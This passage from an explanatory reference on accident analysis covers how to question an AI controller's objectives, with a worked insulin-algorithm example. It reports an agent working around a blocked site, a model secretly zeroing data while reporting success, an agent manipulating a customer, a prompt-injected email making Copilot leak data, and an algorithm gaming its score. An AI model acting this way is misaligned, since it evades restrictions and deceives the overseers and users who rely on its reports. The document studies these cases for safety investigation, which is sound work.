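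A defender of the systemic view could point out that the STPA had already identified the problem, since its more than 400 scenarios include drivers learning that they can jump the queue by ignoring the diversion. However, the team generated these scenarios with France and Thomas's extension to STPA, in which analysts ask about goals, so the example supports asking about them.

An AI agent may respond to a blocked website as the drivers respond to a diversion. The agent in the Medicare breach moved on to a second agency after failing at the first, though nobody has established why. An engineer who expects this behaviour can test a new restriction by giving a copy of the agent a task that the restriction makes difficult and watching what it tries.

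### Knowing which reports to doubt

Controllers supply some of the feedback that their supervisors use. When Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced an experiment's data with zeros, it also reported success. A STAMP analyst would recommend measuring the result independently, which is the right remedy whatever the model was trying to achieve.

But supervisors cannot check everything, and a controller's objective can help them decide what to check first. A plant controller whose objective is to save time has a reason to claim falsely that it ran a safety test, but no obvious reason to lie about the water level in a storage tank. An inspector with time for only one check should look for evidence that the test was run.

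A model's written reasoning can also be misleading, so other evidence helps. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep separate records of what an agent's tools did, such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it. An investigator can compare those records with what the agent claimed.

### The danger of explaining too much

An investigator can explain almost any surprising behaviour by supposing a hidden goal. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study in which a model failed to mention a request it had received, and the researchers took this as spontaneous deception. The model might not have interpreted the request as unethical, in which case it had nothing to hide. After an accident, hindsight would add to the problem, because an investigator who suspected a hidden goal could read earlier, harmless actions as preparation. Investigators should therefore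 state what evidence would count against the objective they suspect.

They might also stop at the model and overlook the human decisions behind it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes how, when a system stays within its guaranteed margin of error, people may treat the margin as a fixed property of the system and forget that it resulted from human decisions. People could come to treat "the model seeks approval" as a fact of nature in the same way, even though a company chose the training and accepted the test results.

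### Who takes the blame

An entry for the AI's objective might also make it easier for a developer to escape responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

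One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled automatic braking that would probably have stopped the car in time. But the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and would not rule out charges against the safety driver. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern in medicine, where a chatbot recommends an unsuitable drug and the nurse who was supposed to check its advice gets the blame.

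Blaming the AI instead of the nurse might still protect the company, though there is some evidence against this. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Although newspapers reported a computer mistake, numerous lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) also found that people who blamed an AI system more blamed its developers more.

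In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring experiment, in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm. Of the 190 who passed a check on both of their cases, 36 percent gave some of the fault to the AI itself at least once. One juror gave 65 percent of the fault to an AI system that had deleted a business's data, and saw no reason to separately blame the company that deployed it, because the company had not been directly involved in the deletion.

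The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the user, the victim or both. Many jurors scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 verdicts the victim or the user received more than proportional scaling would have given them. For example, one juror first gave 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The juror then raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45, and lowered the deployer's to 30.

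These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier study, because a person can blame both an AI system and its developer more strongly, whereas percentages of fault have to add up to 100. The public can blame an AI system, but the system cannot pay compensation, and the victim may lose money when a court reassigns the system's share of the fault.

Nguyen and colleagues discuss vicarious liability as one way to prevent this. Under this rule, an employer answers for an employee's entire share of the fault. If courts treated AI systems like employees, a company would gain nothing by arguing that its AI had its own objective. Accident analysts can apply a similar rule by following every entry about an AI's objective with questions about who trained, tested and approved the system.

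### Adding a question about goals

Analysts already have a way to ask about objectives in France and Thomas's extension to STPA. Analysts using it ask how a human operator chose an action, what the operator believed about the system, and how the operator came to believe it. Phillips and colleagues list prompts for the first question, which include what the goals were, whether they conflicted, and whether the operator's goals differed from the designer's.

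The method was partly a response to STPA's limited guidance on why people behave as they do. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates an early version developed by General Motors and MIT. In its example, a car parking itself does not react to an obstacle. The driver knows that the system is on, that something is in the way and that the system has not reacted, but still does not brake.

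The driver's beliefs about the car and the obstacle do not explain why the driver did not brake, so the analyst looks at the decision. The driver may not know that the brake pedal still works while the car is parking itself, may be trying to switch the system off instead, or may be waiting for it to act. Green and colleagues then tell the analyst to "consider other driver goals". For instance, a driver might want to show a passenger that the car can park itself.

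These questions mostly suit an AI controller, although prompts about fatigue do not. The extension includes a question about how an operator came to hold a belief, but none about how the operator came to have a goal. For an AI controller, that second question would lead the analyst to examine its training. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that an AI controller may pursue objectives consistent with "its learned goals".

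### What investigators need to collect

Answering these questions requires evidence that only the developer or the company using the agent may have. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as a misleading web page, and "cognitive errors" in how the agent observes, understands, decides and acts. They also describe what companies should keep for investigators.

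| Evidence | What it includes | How it could help identify an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside information, written reasoning and actions | Shows what the agent had read before it acted, and whether it behaved similarly elsewhere |
| System documentation and access | Training methods, records of changes, the exact version and access to the model | Shows what training rewarded, and lets investigators rerun the incident |
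| Tool information | What each tool could do, what the agent attempted and any errors | Separates what the agent tried to do from what it managed to do |

The framework has no separate category for objectives. If an agent is asked to find a suitable product and instead manipulates the customer into buying something, the framework classifies this as a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues use this label for observable flaws and do not assume a human-like mind. But the label puts an agent that misunderstood its task in the same broad category as one that understood it and did something else.

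The difference matters in Ezell and colleagues' case study of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a trusted request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information which had happened, and say that investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and the records of Microsoft's changes.

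Such evidence can disappear. At the time, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for no storage. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, while balancing this against cost and privacy.

### A definition of intention

Investigators also need a way to tell what an action was meant to achieve. Ward and colleagues start from a simple definition, in which an agent intended to cause an outcome *o* with action *a* if another action *a′* would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause *o* too. For example, people who water their plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

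In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 20, and he does not care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 100 − 20 = 80, and leaving it alone gives him 0.

| What is guaranteed if Bob does nothing | Value of doing nothing | Value of the fire | Did he intend the outcome? |
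|---|---|---|---|
| He gets the insurance money | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | 80 | No |

Bob foresaw the damage to the car but did not intend it, because damaging the car was not one of his reasons for starting the fire. Some legal concepts of intent also include side effects that are almost certain, so a court might find that he did intend the damage.

An agent can have several reasons for one action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax, but would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. She might still give if one benefit were guaranteed either way, so an investigator who tested the benefits one at a time could miss all three. Ward and colleagues therefore extend the definition of intent to the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good.

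This version of the definition depends on the agent's beliefs and on how much it values each outcome, which investigators cannot observe. Ward and colleagues also give a version based only on behaviour, in which an observer changes the situation and watches whether the agent adapts. The two versions agree if the agent always finds its best option after such a change and adapts only when it gains by doing so. Real AI systems may not meet these conditions. For example, a model that fails to detect that an outcome is already assured may keep acting as before, and the test would wrongly suggest that it never intended the outcome.

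### A sample entry

The entry below is this reference's own illustration, not one from Leveson or the methods above. In the invented case, an insulin algorithm gives a patient four times the usual dose late one evening, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low overnight. The reading before the dose was 9.6 millimoles per litre, and the high-sugar alarm was set to sound at 10. Patients can change the alarm level and tell the algorithm when they are skipping a meal.

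| Part of the entry | What the analyst writes |
|---|---|
| Suspected objective | To keep the high-sugar alarm silent (moderate confidence) |
| Evidence | Doses rise sharply when a reading comes within 0.5 of the alarm level; the training score deducted points for every alarm |
| Rival explanations | The sensor read too high; the algorithm expected a meal, because its simulated patients never skipped one; it was avoiding high blood sugar itself, alarm or no alarm |
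| Test to separate them | Rerun the evening in a simulator with the same version of the algorithm, and change one input at a time: a corrected reading, a notice that the patient is skipping a meal, an alarm level of 20 |
| Constraint that holds either way | A separate device limits the total insulin in any four-hour period, and the algorithm cannot change the limit |
| Questions about development | Who chose the score, which tests could have revealed this behaviour, and who approved overnight use? |

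The change to the alarm level applies Ward and colleagues' definition. With the alarm at 20, an ordinary dose would also keep it silent. If the algorithm then gives an ordinary dose, it was probably giving the large one to prevent the alarm. If the dose shrinks only when the patient reports skipping a meal, the algorithm was probably expecting food, and its developers should add missed meals to the training. If no single change reduces the dose, the algorithm may be avoiding high blood sugar itself or may have several reasons, and the analyst should try combining the changes.

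The hospital should install the limit before anyone runs these tests, because it reduces the danger under all four explanations. Guaranteed checking had the same advantage for the two controllers that skipped safety tests. The tests would then help the developer decide what to change in the algorithm and help the hospital judge whether other patients are at risk.

The entry contains no judgement of fault. Even if the suspected objective is correct, the algorithm did not choose the larger dose in order to cause low blood sugar, which was a side effect. The entry also records that the training score penalised alarms, which helps explain how the algorithm came to behave this way. Whether the developers were careless to choose that score is a separate question, and the table would be the same whatever a court decided.
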